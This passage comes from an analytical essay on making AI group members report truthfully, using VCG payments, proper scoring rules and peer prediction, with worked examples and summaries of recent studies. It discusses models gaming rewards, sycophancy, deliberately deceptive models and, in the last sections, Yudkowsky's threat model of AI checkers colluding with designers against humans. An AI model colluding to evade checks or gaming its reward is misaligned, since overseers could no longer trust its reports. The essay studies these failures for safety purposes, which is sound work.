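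The example is weak because these two members would get their way by voting honestly, since they already form a majority against the premise that links warming to cuts. Moen suggests that lying can still be worthwhile as insurance, in case other members change their minds or are lying themselves. A small change to the tenure case gives an example that doesn't rely on insurance. Suppose tenure also requires a doctorate, and all three members know that the candidate has one. If Jack and Kim both vote that she doesn't, she is rejected. Given Kim's lie, Jack has to tell some lie to keep the candidate from getting tenure, and the same is true of Kim given Jack's lie. Their votes are therefore an equilibrium in which the committee holds a belief that all its members know to be false.

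Members may also lie to fit in. Moen cites List and Pettit's own observation that members who would rather agree with the others than tell the truth may all deny something they all believe, if each expects the rest to deny it. This could also happen in groups of language models, which often follow majorities.

The last step of Moen's argument is the most doubtful. Individual people also deny inconvenient facts. Moen imagines a woman, Linda, who rejects the evidence about emissions because she doesn't want to consume less. Moen answers that Linda, unlike the party, doesn't contain smaller agents with strategies. But an observer who takes the intentional stance is supposed to ignore what a system contains. If the observer can predict Linda's denial from her wish to go on consuming, the observer can predict the party's denial from its opposition to cuts. The tenure committee's denial of the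 doctorate would be harder to predict, since the committee could have given other grounds for the rejection, but the same is true of a person looking for an excuse.

Even if an observer has to study the members, the group may still be an agent. *Explaining collective agency* argues that the members' beliefs and intentions should be the main evidence for the group's. On this view, discovering that Jack and Kim lied helps an observer interpret the committee. She might conclude, for example, that it is determined to reject the candidate and that the doctorate is a pretext. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) holds instead that talk of group agents can be useful but only individuals are real agents.

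List and Pettit respond to the claim that members often gain by misreporting. They want groups to be *incentive-compatible*, meaning that reporting truthfully is each member's best response. According to Moen, they suggest two ways to do this. A group can choose a procedure that suits what its members already care about, such as voting on premises when the members are reason-oriented. Or it can try to change what they care about, perhaps by building a culture in which people esteem one another for honesty. Moen objects that a theory of group agents should work for real people, but the first way depends on luck and the second, as List and Pettit themselves admit, is hard to achieve.

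The objection is weaker for groups of AI systems, because developers have far more control over what the members are trained and told to do than a party has over its politicians. Developers still can't be sure that the training has worked. Another option is to leave the members' other interests alone and reward them in a way that makes honesty worthwhile. This is consistent with Theorem 3, because members could still sometimes change the group's judgment by lying but would no longer gain by it. The right rewards depend on whether members disagree about what they want or about what is true, and on whether anyone will later find out the truth.

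### VCG payments, when members want different things

Suppose a company can upgrade either its database or its search engine this month. Three agents, one each for the sales, support and research departments, know how many dollars each upgrade would be worth to their own department.

| | Database | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales** | 60 | 10 |
| **Support** | 20 | 50 |
| **Research** | 10 | 40 |
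| **Total** | 90 | 100 |

If the company simply asked for these values and chose the higher total, the sales agent could get the database upgrade by claiming that it was worth 100. The VCG mechanism prevents this with a charge. As *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (2026) sets out, it has three steps: the members report their values, the mechanism chooses the option with the highest total, and each member pays for the loss that its report causes the others. Member i's payment is

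t_i = max_x Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x) − Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x\*)

where v_j(x) is the value that member j reports for option x, and x\* is the option chosen. The first sum is the most the others could have had if i had not taken part, and the second is what they actually get.

With honest reports, the search engine wins. Without the support agent, the database would have won 70 to 50, so the support agent pays 20 and is left with 50 − 20 = 30. The research agent also pays 20, since without it the database would have won 80 to 60. The sales agent pays nothing, because its report doesn't change the decision.

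If the sales agent now exaggerates and the database wins, the others get 30 instead of 90, so the sales agent must pay the difference of 60. The database is worth 60 to its department, so it gains nothing. If it had told the truth, the search engine would have won and it would have gained 10.

Honesty is always best under this rule, for a reason that *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) presents as a short piece of algebra. A member's value minus its payment equals

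v_i(x\*) + Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x\*) − max_x Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x)

The last term doesn't depend on what member i reports. The rest is the total value to the whole group, with the others' values taken as reported. So each member wants the option with the highest total, and reporting truthfully makes the mechanism choose it. This holds even if the others lie. The algebra also shows that, as long as no values are negative, an honest member never ends up worse off than if it got nothing and paid nothing.

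*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) contrasts this with an auction that pays suppliers whatever costs they state. A rational supplier would then overstate its costs to make a profit. The VCG mechanism is named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who developed it in papers published between 1961 and 1973.

The mechanism assumes that members value money, or some substitute, on the same scale as the outcomes. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) gives each member's utility as v_i − t_i, the value of the outcome minus the payment. Agents that work for different companies could pay with their owners' money. Copies of a model inside one company would need something like a computing allowance, and the mechanism would work only if they valued the allowance in the right proportion to the outcomes.

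Another weakness is that the payments don't generally add up to zero. Here the company collects 40 dollars, and returning the money in a way that depends on the reports could bring back the incentive to lie. The mechanism also doesn't protect against members who coordinate their lies. If the support agent claims that the search engine is worth 80 and the research agent claims 70, neither changes the decision on its own any longer, so neither pays anything. Each saves 20 dollars at the company's expense. Copies of one model might be particularly good at finding such an arrangement.

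*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* also describes a theorem by Kevin Roberts that bears on Moen's argument. Suppose there are at least three options, members may place any values on them, and every option can win. Then a rule can make honesty the best policy through payments only if it always picks the option with the highest value of

Σ_i k_i v_i(x) + C(x)

where the weights k_i and the bonuses C(x) are fixed in advance. In this setting, then, a group whose payments make honesty best for every member chooses as a single agent would if its goal were a fixed weighted sum of the members' goals. This is why Jørgensen and colleagues could treat their simulated countries as single agents without any error in principle when citizens voted under VCG. Moen's claim that strategic members make groups hard to interpret doesn't apply to such a group.

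That reply covers only choices between outcomes, not beliefs, so a tenure committee that used VCG would learn how much its members wanted the candidate but not whether she could teach. It also assumes that members work out what is best for them. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reports tests in which some language models bid more truthfully than others, even in a simple VCG auction for one item.

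### Scoring rules, when the truth comes out later

An agent might believe that a server has a 70 per cent chance of failing this month. At the end of the month everyone will know whether it failed, so the group can pay the agent according to how accurate its forecast was. The group could pay 1 minus the distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the server fails and 0 if it doesn't, or it could pay 1 minus the square of that distance. The table shows the payment the agent would expect, given its 70 per cent belief, for three possible reports.

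| Report | 1 minus the distance | 1 minus the squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| **50 per cent** | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| **70 per cent (honest)** | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| **100 per cent** | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The agent does best by claiming to be certain if the group uses the plain distance, and by telling the truth if it uses the square. A payment rule is *proper* if no other forecast has a higher expected payment than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a lower one. Glenn Brier proposed the squared rule for weather forecasts in 1950.

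To see why the square works, let p be the probability that the agent believes and r the one it reports. Its expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The agent's report r affects only (r − p)², the penalty for misreporting, which is zero when r equals p. It doesn't affect p(1 − p), which reflects the agent's uncertainty. The agent also gains by learning more before it reports, since its reward is higher on average when evidence has moved p closer to 0 or 1.

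The formula also shows that an agent loses little by telling a small lie. If it reports 80 per cent instead of 70, it expects to lose only 0.01. Suppose the group buys a spare for any server with a forecast of 80 per cent or more, and the agent wants one. It will lie if the spare is worth more to it than 0.01. The group can multiply all the payments by 1,000, which raises the expected loss from this lie to 10, but to choose the multiplier it needs some idea of how much its members care about its decisions.

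Scoring rules therefore assume that the agent wants the highest expected payment, has no larger interest in what the group does with the forecast, and can't influence the outcome. An agent that runs programs on the server could forecast a failure and then cause one. The outcome also has to become known whatever the group decides. If the group replaces every server that is forecast as likely to fail, it will never learn which of them would have failed. A tenure committee likewise can't observe how a candidate it rejected would have taught its students.

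### Peer prediction, when the truth never comes out

Some reports can never be checked against an outcome. Examples in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) include labels for machine learning data, students' grades for one another's work and customers' product reviews. *Peer prediction* pays each member according to how its report relates to other members' reports.

Suppose two raters judge whether a chatbot's answers are good. Half of the answers are good. Each rater forms an impression that is right 80 per cent of the time, and once the true quality is fixed, one rater's mistakes don't make the other's more likely. The simplest scheme pays both raters 1 when they agree. If they are honest, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

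0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If both raters always say "yes", they agree every time and each earns 1. Honesty is also an equilibrium, since a rater with an honest partner earns 0.68 by being honest and only 0.5 by always saying "yes". But both raters earn more in the equilibrium where they always say "yes", and they can do that without reading the answers.

A 2005 paper by Nolan Miller and colleagues started the field with a subtler method. As *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains, the method rewards a report for how well it predicts the report of a randomly chosen peer. When a rater says "yes", the group calculates a 0.68 probability that the peer will also say "yes", then uses a proper scoring rule to score that forecast against the peer's actual report. Under the squared rule, a rater with an honest partner expects a score of about 0.78 if it reports its true impression and 0.65 if it reports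 the opposite. But two raters who always say "yes" score about 0.90 each, so this method has the same problem as rewarding raters for agreeing.

It also requires the group to know in advance how the raters' impressions are related, which is where the 0.68 came from. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to avoid this requirement. One, from a 2004 paper by Drazen Prelec, gets the information from the raters themselves. The other gives them many similar tasks and compares their reports across tasks.

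Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh took the second approach in 2013, with a scheme now known as *correlated agreement*. A rater earns 1 if its report on a task matches the other rater's report on the same task, and loses 1 if it matches the other rater's report on a different task. Honest raters match on the same task with probability 0.68. On different tasks they match only by chance, with probability 0.5, so each earns 0.18 on average. Raters who always say "yes" match on different tasks as often as on the same one, so they earn nothing.

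| What the raters do | Payment for agreement | Correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Both are honest** | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| **Both always say "yes"** | 1 | 0 |
| **One is honest, the other always says "yes"** | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Both swap "yes" and "no"** | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| **One is honest, the other swaps** | 0.32 | −0.18 |

The scheme can't distinguish honest raters from raters who both report the opposite of what they think. Feng and colleagues note that no scheme can do so from the reports alone, but that it may be enough to know whether good or bad answers are more common. If the group knew that 70 per cent of the chatbot's answers were good, a majority of "no" reports would suggest that the raters were reversing their reports. This doesn't help here, because good and bad answers are equally common. The group could instead include a few answers whose quality it already knows. On ten of these,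 an honest rater would be right about eight times and one who reversed their reports about twice.

Correlated agreement assumes that the tasks are alike, so that before anyone looks at them, each pair of impressions has the same probability on every task. In the simple version with two answers, the raters' impressions must also be positively correlated, so that each way of agreeing is more likely than either way of disagreeing. *Theorist Toolbox* notes that a constant report does at least as well as an honest one if one rater's impression carries no information about the other's.

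The standard results also assume that each rater uses the same strategy on every task, so they don't cover a rater that changes its strategy as it learns which reports earn more. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) drops this assumption for a related payment rule, allowing a rater's report on one task to depend on what it saw on all the others.

For AI raters, the most worrying assumption is that they can base their reports only on their impressions of quality. Suppose half of the chatbot's answers are long, and both raters say "yes" only to the long ones, without reading further. They always match on the same task and match half the time on different tasks, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 each, almost three times as much as honest raters. Peer prediction rewards raters for what they have in common, and models with similar training may share many shortcuts and mistakes.

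Payments based on peers' reports also have to outweigh whatever a member would gain by lying. Suppose the tenure committee judges many similar candidates, its members' impressions of teaching are as accurate as those of the two raters, and it pays 100 dollars per point. If Jack thinks a candidate is a good teacher and his peer is honest, he expects to gain 18 dollars by saying so and to lose 18 by saying the opposite. Lying costs him 36 dollars, so he will still lie if keeping the candidate out is worth more than that to him.

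## Truthful reporting by agents that learn

A payment rule can make honesty a member's best response, but the member still has to find that response. Two raters who understood correlated agreement and expected each other to be honest could work out that they should be honest too. A trained model instead tries many responses during training, and the training program makes the ones that earned more reward more likely. It might never reach the honest equilibrium, even if it would have no reason to leave once there. Moen's complaint would then apply again, because the group could hold judgments that don't reflect its members' evidence.

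### Learning without regret

Feng and colleagues study two raters that judge a new item every round and learn from their payments. They are paid by correlated agreement, which uses the other rater's report from the previous round as the report on a different task. In each round, a rater picks one of four strategies: report its impression honestly, report the opposite, always say "yes" or always say "no".

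A common requirement for a learner is that it has *no regret*, meaning that its average payoff over time approaches that of the best single strategy in hindsight. This requirement is too weak to ensure truthful reporting. Suppose both raters say "yes" in every round and so earn nothing. Saying "no" would also have earned nothing, because it would have matched neither the other rater's current report nor the previous one. No other strategy would have done better, so both raters have no regret even though neither looked at the items.

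Changing the payments doesn't solve the problem. Feng and colleagues prove that for any payment rule based on a fixed number of recent rounds, some no-regret learners ignore what they see. In the proof, each rater makes up a stream of impressions and learns how best to report them. The other rater's reports are also unrelated to the real items, so a rater would earn no more by using real impressions.

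### Five rounds with two raters

Feng and colleagues therefore restrict how the raters learn. Each rater keeps a running total of what each strategy would have earned against the other rater's actual reports, and chooses by these totals alone. The learning rule must treat the four strategies alike, never make a strategy with a lower total more likely than one with a higher total, and almost always choose a strategy whose total is far enough ahead. Hedge, a standard algorithm, meets these conditions by picking each strategy with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its total.

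The table follows the first of the two raters from the chatbot example. Each rater's impressions are right 80 per cent of the time. The second rater is honest and said "yes" just before the first round shown. The last four columns give the running totals.

| Round | First rater's impression | Second rater's report | Honest | Reversed | Always "yes" | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | No | No | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
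| **2** | Yes | Yes | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | Yes | No | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **4** | No | No | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **5** | Yes | Yes | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

In round 3 the raters' impressions differ. An honest "yes" matches only the second rater's previous report, so honesty loses a point. Under Hedge, the first rater would then choose honesty and "always no" each with a probability of 44 per cent. In round 4 the second rater repeats its previous report, so no strategy gains or loses points. After round 5, the probability of honesty is 78 per cent.

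The totals for honesty and reversal always add up to zero, because one report matches exactly when the other doesn't. The totals for the two constant strategies stay between −1 and 1, because "always yes" gains a point when the second rater switches from "no" to "yes" and loses it when the rater switches back, and "always no" does the opposite. So only honesty or reversal can build up a large lead. Against an honest partner, honesty gains 0.18 points a round on average, so its total is about 18 after 100 rounds. Hedge would then choose another strategy only about once in 30 million rounds.

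Most of the proof concerns the danger of a standoff, in which one rater has learned to be honest and the other to reverse. Each rater's behaviour then loses it points on average, so their leads shrink until at least one of them wavers. Once neither is firmly committed, the chance that a run of luck takes both to the same side within a certain number of rounds never falls below some positive minimum, so this eventually happens. From then on, each rater's behaviour increases the other's lead, and they are increasingly unlikely to turn back.

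The raters therefore end up either both honest or both reversing, and Feng and colleagues count both outcomes as truthful. If all the totals start at zero, the two outcomes are equally likely, because neither the payments nor the learning rule favours one over the other.

In November 2026 Feng and colleagues corrected the theorem after Sergey Alexeev pointed out a problem with its claim of convergence. They added the condition that a rater's chance of straying from the leading strategy must fall quickly as the lead grows. If the chance were 1 divided by the lead, and the lead grew by one point a round, the expected number of times the rater strayed would be 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ..., which grows without limit. The rater would keep straying, though more and more rarely. Under Hedge the chance falls exponentially, so the rater eventually stops straying.

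The theorem covers two raters, two possible answers and learning rules that stay the same over time. The accompanying simulations don't test it properly because their signals broke one of its assumptions and their measure of convergence also counted raters that had settled on a constant answer.

### Peer elicitation games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. A generator model answers questions, and three discriminator models each judge whether an answer is correct. A program prompts the generator for either a correct or an incorrect answer and rewards it if the discriminators' majority verdict matches the request. The discriminators' rewards depend only on one another's verdicts. The models' parameters stay fixed, but after each round the program raises the probabilities of outputs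 that would increase each model's reward.

To calculate a payment, the program divides the tasks into two batches and counts how often each combination of the discriminators' verdicts occurs in each batch.

| | Second says "correct" | Second says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| **First says "correct"** | 2 | 1 |
| **First says "incorrect"** | 0 | 1 |

The *determinant* of this table is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other, or 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2. If the second batch also has a determinant of 2, each discriminator earns 2 × 2 = 4 from the two batches. If the second discriminator always reported "correct", the right-hand column would contain only zeros, so the determinant and the payment would be zero.

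The *determinant mutual information* between the two sets of reports is the absolute value of the determinant when probabilities replace the counts. The honest chatbot raters both say "yes" with probability 0.34, both say "no" with probability 0.34, and disagree in each of the two possible ways with probability 0.16, so the determinant is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. If one rater instead says "yes" with probability a when its impression is "yes", and with probability b when its impression is "no", this multiplies the determinant by a − b. The factor is 1 for an honest rater, 0 for one that ignores its impressions and −1 for one that always reverses them. It always lies between −1 and 1, so no distortion can increase the determinant mutual information.

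The program multiplies two determinants because a single one can be negative, but this removes the penalty for a discriminator that reverses all its verdicts. Reversing them changes the sign of both determinants and leaves their product the same, even if everyone else is honest. Under correlated agreement, the discriminator would lose 0.18 points per task instead of gaining 0.18.

Apart from reversal, honesty maximises a discriminator's expected payment whatever the others do. This holds if there are at least four tasks, the tasks are alike, each discriminator uses one strategy for all of them, and the discriminators' errors are independent given the truth. Chen and colleagues also prove that total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the bound on average regret falls to a tenth when there are a hundred times as many rounds. The discriminators' policies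 converge to the truthful equilibrium if the learning rate is suitable.

For these learning results, Chen and colleagues assume that the discriminators start near a truthful policy and stay near it. Feng and colleagues let their raters start anywhere, but the raters may end up reversed. Chen and colleagues avoid this largely by assuming that the discriminators start out nearly truthful.

All the models in the experiments had about 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four sets of exam-style questions. The middle column shows the best of four other ways of ranking answers, each followed by a majority vote.

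| | Best single discriminator before the game | Best other method, with a vote | Vote after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC-Easy** | 90.4 | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| **ARC-Challenge** | 82.9 | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| **MMLU** | 62.7 | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| **GPQA** | 17.4 | 18.1 | 22.5 |

The gains are as large as 11 percentage points over the other methods, but between 1 and 8 over the best single discriminator. On GPQA, even the improved score is below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four options. Chen and colleagues also point out that their small models beat the much larger LLaMA-65B, which scored 56 per cent on ARC-Challenge, but one of the discriminators already scored far higher than that without the game.

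The theory doesn't really explain these gains. An honest verdict can still be wrong, so a rule that only made models honest would improve their accuracy only if they had been misreporting their judgments. Yet on MMLU one discriminator's accuracy rose from 42 to 69 per cent, and all three finished within a percentage point of one another. Chen and colleagues think the rewards brought out knowledge that the models already had. The rewards may also have moved the weaker models towards verdicts that the others shared. Comparing the results with an average of the three models' initial probabilities would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper's baselines don't include one.

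### Scoring answers by what they help to predict

A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" is easy to count, but most of what language models write is longer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, extend peer prediction to free text. Several *participants* answer the same question, and a separate model, the *expert*, tries to predict one participant's answer (the target) with and without seeing another's (the source). The source's score is

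log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

where P is the probability that the expert gives to the target's exact text. If seeing the source's answer raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the source scores log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source scores −0.69. All participants take turns as source and target. Before each prediction, the expert sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so that it can learn how the two tend to be related.

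Someone who solves a tricky problem is often better at guessing other people's mistakes than someone who gets it wrong is at guessing the right solution. So a good answer should be a better guide to other people's answers than a bad one. The expert doesn't need to know which answer is right.

Qiu and colleagues' Theorem 1 assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, that is, they agree before anyone answers on how likely each combination of answers is. Under this assumption, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. When everyone is honest, a source's expected score is the mutual information between its answer and the target's. Distorting an answer can reduce that information but can't increase it.

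Models with different training data won't share a prior. Theorem 2 lets priors differ, as long as they come from the same population and don't differ too much. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, meaning that with high probability no one can gain more than a small amount ε by lying. A lie that exploits one expert's unusual beliefs is unlikely to work on a large and varied panel. The theorem requires more experts and participants as ε shrinks and as priors become more varied.

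To test the method in training, Qiu and colleagues first damaged an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then had four copies of Llama answer questions, with one instructed to deceive, and used a 135-million-parameter model as the expert. They trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher score. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the direct ratings of a 7-billion-parameter judge. However, three of the four copies were honest, so the setup gave honest answers a majority.

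The evaluation results are stranger, because weaker experts often did better. The table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For comparison, it includes a judge of the same size that simply rates each answer.

| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| **135 million** | 0.10 | 0.04 |
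| **360 million** | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| **0.5 billion** | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| **1 billion** | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| **3 billion** | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| **7 billion** | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the answer alone learns little from a witness, but a weak juror relies on the witness, so honest testimony helps a lot and misleading testimony is very harmful. In their tests on deceptive participants, direct ratings became worse than random guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times the expert's size.

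But with the largest expert in the table, correct answers tended to score lower than incorrect ones. A developer who picked the wrong expert would train a model towards error. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying out several experts on questions with known answers, which is sensible, but the method then still needs some ground truth. Results also varied by subject. When they averaged scores and accuracy within each domain, the correlation between the two was about 0.8 for mathematics and biology, close to zero for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

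### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use peer prediction against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. Their raters are 64 responses from one model to the same question. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of how common the answers will be. The reward comes from Prelec's 2004 method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, and has two parts. One part scores the prediction, and the other gives each answer

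log (actual share of responses / predicted share)

Suppose a user insists that a false statement is true, and 70 per cent of the responses agree. If every response includes a prediction that only 20 per cent will say "false", the 30 per cent that say "false" each score log(0.3/0.2) = 0.41, and those that agree with the user each score log(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. Under this rule a minority can score higher than the majority, which can't happen when raters get a fixed number of points for every peer who agrees with them.

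In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, this training cut the share of answers that changed under the user's influence from 23 to 4 per cent and raised accuracy under that influence from 80 to 93 per cent. Training on the correct answers with the same algorithm did about as well, so leaving them out made little difference. A simpler method that also uses correct answers brought the share down to 1 per cent with about an eightieth of the computation. Results for four other small models were mixed. Three hardly changed on the same test, although one of those had been fairly resistant from the start.

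Mytsyk and colleagues also tried other peer-prediction rewards, and the results give reason to doubt that equilibrium theorems predict what training will produce. Robust Bayesian Truth Serum makes honesty an equilibrium in any group of three or more, while the original guarantees this only in very large groups. Yet training with the robust version raised the share of changed answers by 11 percentage points. Peer Truth Serum, which has the weakest guarantee, cut it by 15 points. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on whether a reward is larger for rarer answers. But a reward for the prediction alone also cut the share by 14 points, which they can't explain, since it doesn't directly reward one answer over another. They ran each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

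### Reversed labels and collusion

Reversal is the easiest objection to answer. Correlated agreement and the other rules for yes-or-no reports can't detect it, but a few questions with known answers can. A model that starts out mostly honest is also unlikely to drift into always reversing its reports, because reversing only some of them brings a lower reward than reversing none or all. If both chatbot raters reversed a quarter of their reports at random, each one's reward under correlated agreement would fall from 0.18 to 0.045, and if they reversed half, it would fall to zero. Mytsyk and colleagues describe this drop in reward as a valley between honesty and reversal.

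Collusion is harder to rule out. In a test by Qiu and colleagues with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once half of the participants were deceptive. With a much weaker expert of 360 million parameters, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed with three. Even then, a deceptive participant would usually have raised its score by switching to honesty on its own.

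That is reassuring for participants that learn separately, but copies of one model don't learn separately, since each training step changes all of them together. Mytsyk and colleagues address this case with a theorem about groups whose members all follow the same rule for turning beliefs into answers. In a very large group, no such rule can earn the members more than answering honestly does.

Training can still get stuck with every response earning zero reward. This happens if all 64 responses give the same answer and confidently predict it. The training algorithm compares each response's reward with the group's average, so when the rewards are all equal, it stops changing the model. Two of the reported runs got stuck this way, one of them with the part of the reward for accurate predictions removed. While the model is converging on a single answer, that answer can earn a bonus because it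 becomes common faster than the predictions adjust.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

The theorems on collusion assume that members can coordinate only on their beliefs about the answer, but real models can also coordinate on other features, such as the answer's length. Under correlated agreement, raters that all say "yes" to every long answer earn 0.5 each, compared with 0.18 each if all are honest. Suppose a rater meets peers at random and a share s of them judge by length. Honesty then earns 0.18(1 − s) on average, and judging by length earns 0.5s. Honesty earns more until s reaches about 26 per cent, so honest raters can resist a few peers that judge by length. Above that share every learner has a reason to switch, and a group in which a third already judge by length will learn to do it completely.

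The shared habit doesn't have to concern the task. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, gave language models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. The strings gave no reason to prefer any letter, but some pairs of models still agreed more than chance would explain, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If a pair with a score of 0.35 chose all four letters equally often, the correlated agreement mechanism would reward them with about 0.26 per string for meaningless answers.

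Looking for surprisingly common answers doesn't reliably help either. On 35 very hard yes-or-no questions, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the answer that was *not* surprisingly popular was right 80 per cent of the time. The method works for people when an informed minority knows the truth and expects most others to get it wrong. For example, most people who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania also know that many others will say Philadelphia. The models rarely included such a minority. They were much better at predicting one another's answers than at telling which answers were true. These experiments combined answers from existing models and didn't train any, so they don't contradict the improvements in training. But they suggest that a model rewarded on the basis of other models' answers may learn more about those models than about the world.

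None of the theorems resolves this objection, because they guarantee only that members will report what they believe. If all members believe the same falsehood, they will all honestly report it. This is a practical problem, because measurements show that models' errors are correlated. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight candidate answers to a medical question often agreed, and on three sets of questions between 13 and 22 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong. On the hardest set, 79 per cent were wrong.

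Evidence from outside the group can correct some wrong answers. When the researchers in that study retrieved evidence against each unanimous answer and asked again, the majority abandoned 14 to 27 per cent of the wrong answers but only 3 to 6 per cent of the right ones. Telling the model to play devil's advocate, without new evidence, overturned none. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues recommend checking answers with external tools, or training members differently enough that they make different mistakes.

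### What the reward teaches

In the classical theory, members already want the payment, so the designer only has to choose the right one. A trained model, however, may not have reward as a goal. The reward determines which behaviour training reinforces, but many goals could produce the same behaviour. A model might learn to aim for accuracy, or it might learn to write what a small expert finds predictable. Both get the same reward if they lead to the same answers in training.

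Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large group, honest responses earn more on average than sycophantic ones, but they say this doesn't prove that training will reduce sycophancy. They expected sycophancy to increase early in training, while the predictions were still inaccurate, and it did in four of five runs. A developer who stopped training too soon could therefore end up with a more sycophantic model than they started with.

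Some evidence suggests that the models learn more than how to do well on the test. SmolLM3 also improved under a prompt that never asked for predictions, although it had trained only with one that did. Qiu and colleagues found that their scores could identify deceptive answers from models that had never trained on those scores, including one that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback. But neither experiment tested a model that understood the scoring and had a reason to exploit it. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), a model that learned from its prompt how a different information-based reward worked sometimes tried to game it.

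A developer could look for such a difference by changing the reward for honesty after training. If the raters in a group keep reporting their impressions when the rewards stop, or when a new shortcut would earn more reward, they have probably learned something close to honesty. If they switch to the shortcut, an observer would predict their behavior better by assuming they pursue the reward.

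## Whether separate AI systems would come to act as one agent

VCG payments, peer prediction and any scheme in which AI systems check one another stop working if the members coordinate their lies. For example, developers might have one system design something and another look for traps in the design, relying on the checker having no reason to protect the designer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler, who both write about AI safety, disagree about whether this could work with systems much more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky expects such systems to cooperate so well that they would behave as a single agent, while Drexler thinks developers can easily prevent such cooperation.

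### Yudkowsky's case for unity

Yudkowsky made the argument in 2022. It rests on four premises:

1. The systems have something to gain from cooperating with one another. This holds unless their goals are exact opposites.
2. Each system can reason about the others' programs, or about which programs they probably have, well enough to predict whether they would keep a bargain.
3. Each system can make its own cooperation depend on that prediction.
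4. Humans can't reason about the systems in this way, so they can't join the bargain and can't count on detecting it.

Yudkowsky concludes that twenty superintelligent systems with different goals would cooperate with one another but not with humanity. In one of his examples, an AI that wants as many staples as possible produces designs, and another that wants paper clips checks them for danger. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it gets more paper clips by letting the design through than by reporting the danger.

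Agents A and B on the message board show why conditional cooperation matters. Under their original scoring rule, both withheld their results and scored 1 when they could have scored 3. If each agent can read the other's program before acting, and A's program posts only if it can establish that B will post too, B can no longer score 4 by withholding while A posts. B can score 3 if its program posts, or 1 if it doesn't. The agents can therefore cooperate without caring about each other or sharing a goal.

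The argument doesn't establish which bargain the systems would strike. If a designer insists on nine tenths of the universe and a checker insists on half, they can read each other perfectly and still get nothing. Yudkowsky would probably reply that systems so much more intelligent than people would find a way to settle this, but that doesn't follow from the premises. He has also conceded that a formal proof is unlikely, because some possible set of twenty superintelligences would contain one that defects.

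### Drexler's case for fragility

Drexler published his argument in 2019 and restated it with some additions in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He thinks collusion depends on circumstances, most of which developers control.

| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of systems** | Few | Many |
| **Effect of a defector** | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless everyone joins |
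| **Similarity** | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| **Communication** | Free between any two systems | Only through limited channels |
| **Decisions** | Repeated and visible to others | Made once and mostly hidden |
| **Knowledge** | All the systems know these circumstances | The systems lack much of this knowledge |

Developers have ordinary reasons to choose the options in the right-hand column. Several different systems produce better proposals than one, and critics with different training catch more errors. A fixed model that keeps no memory between problems gives more stable results, and a system that works on one part of a problem rarely needs to know about the rest.

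Suppose a trap stays hidden only if all the critics keep quiet, and each critic has a 20 per cent chance of exposing it. With one critic, the trap stays hidden 80 per cent of the time. With ten critics that decide independently, it stays hidden about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). But if the ten are copies that always make the same choice, the figure is still 80 per cent. Adding critics therefore helps only if their choices can differ, and copies of one model often act alike even when they don't communicate.

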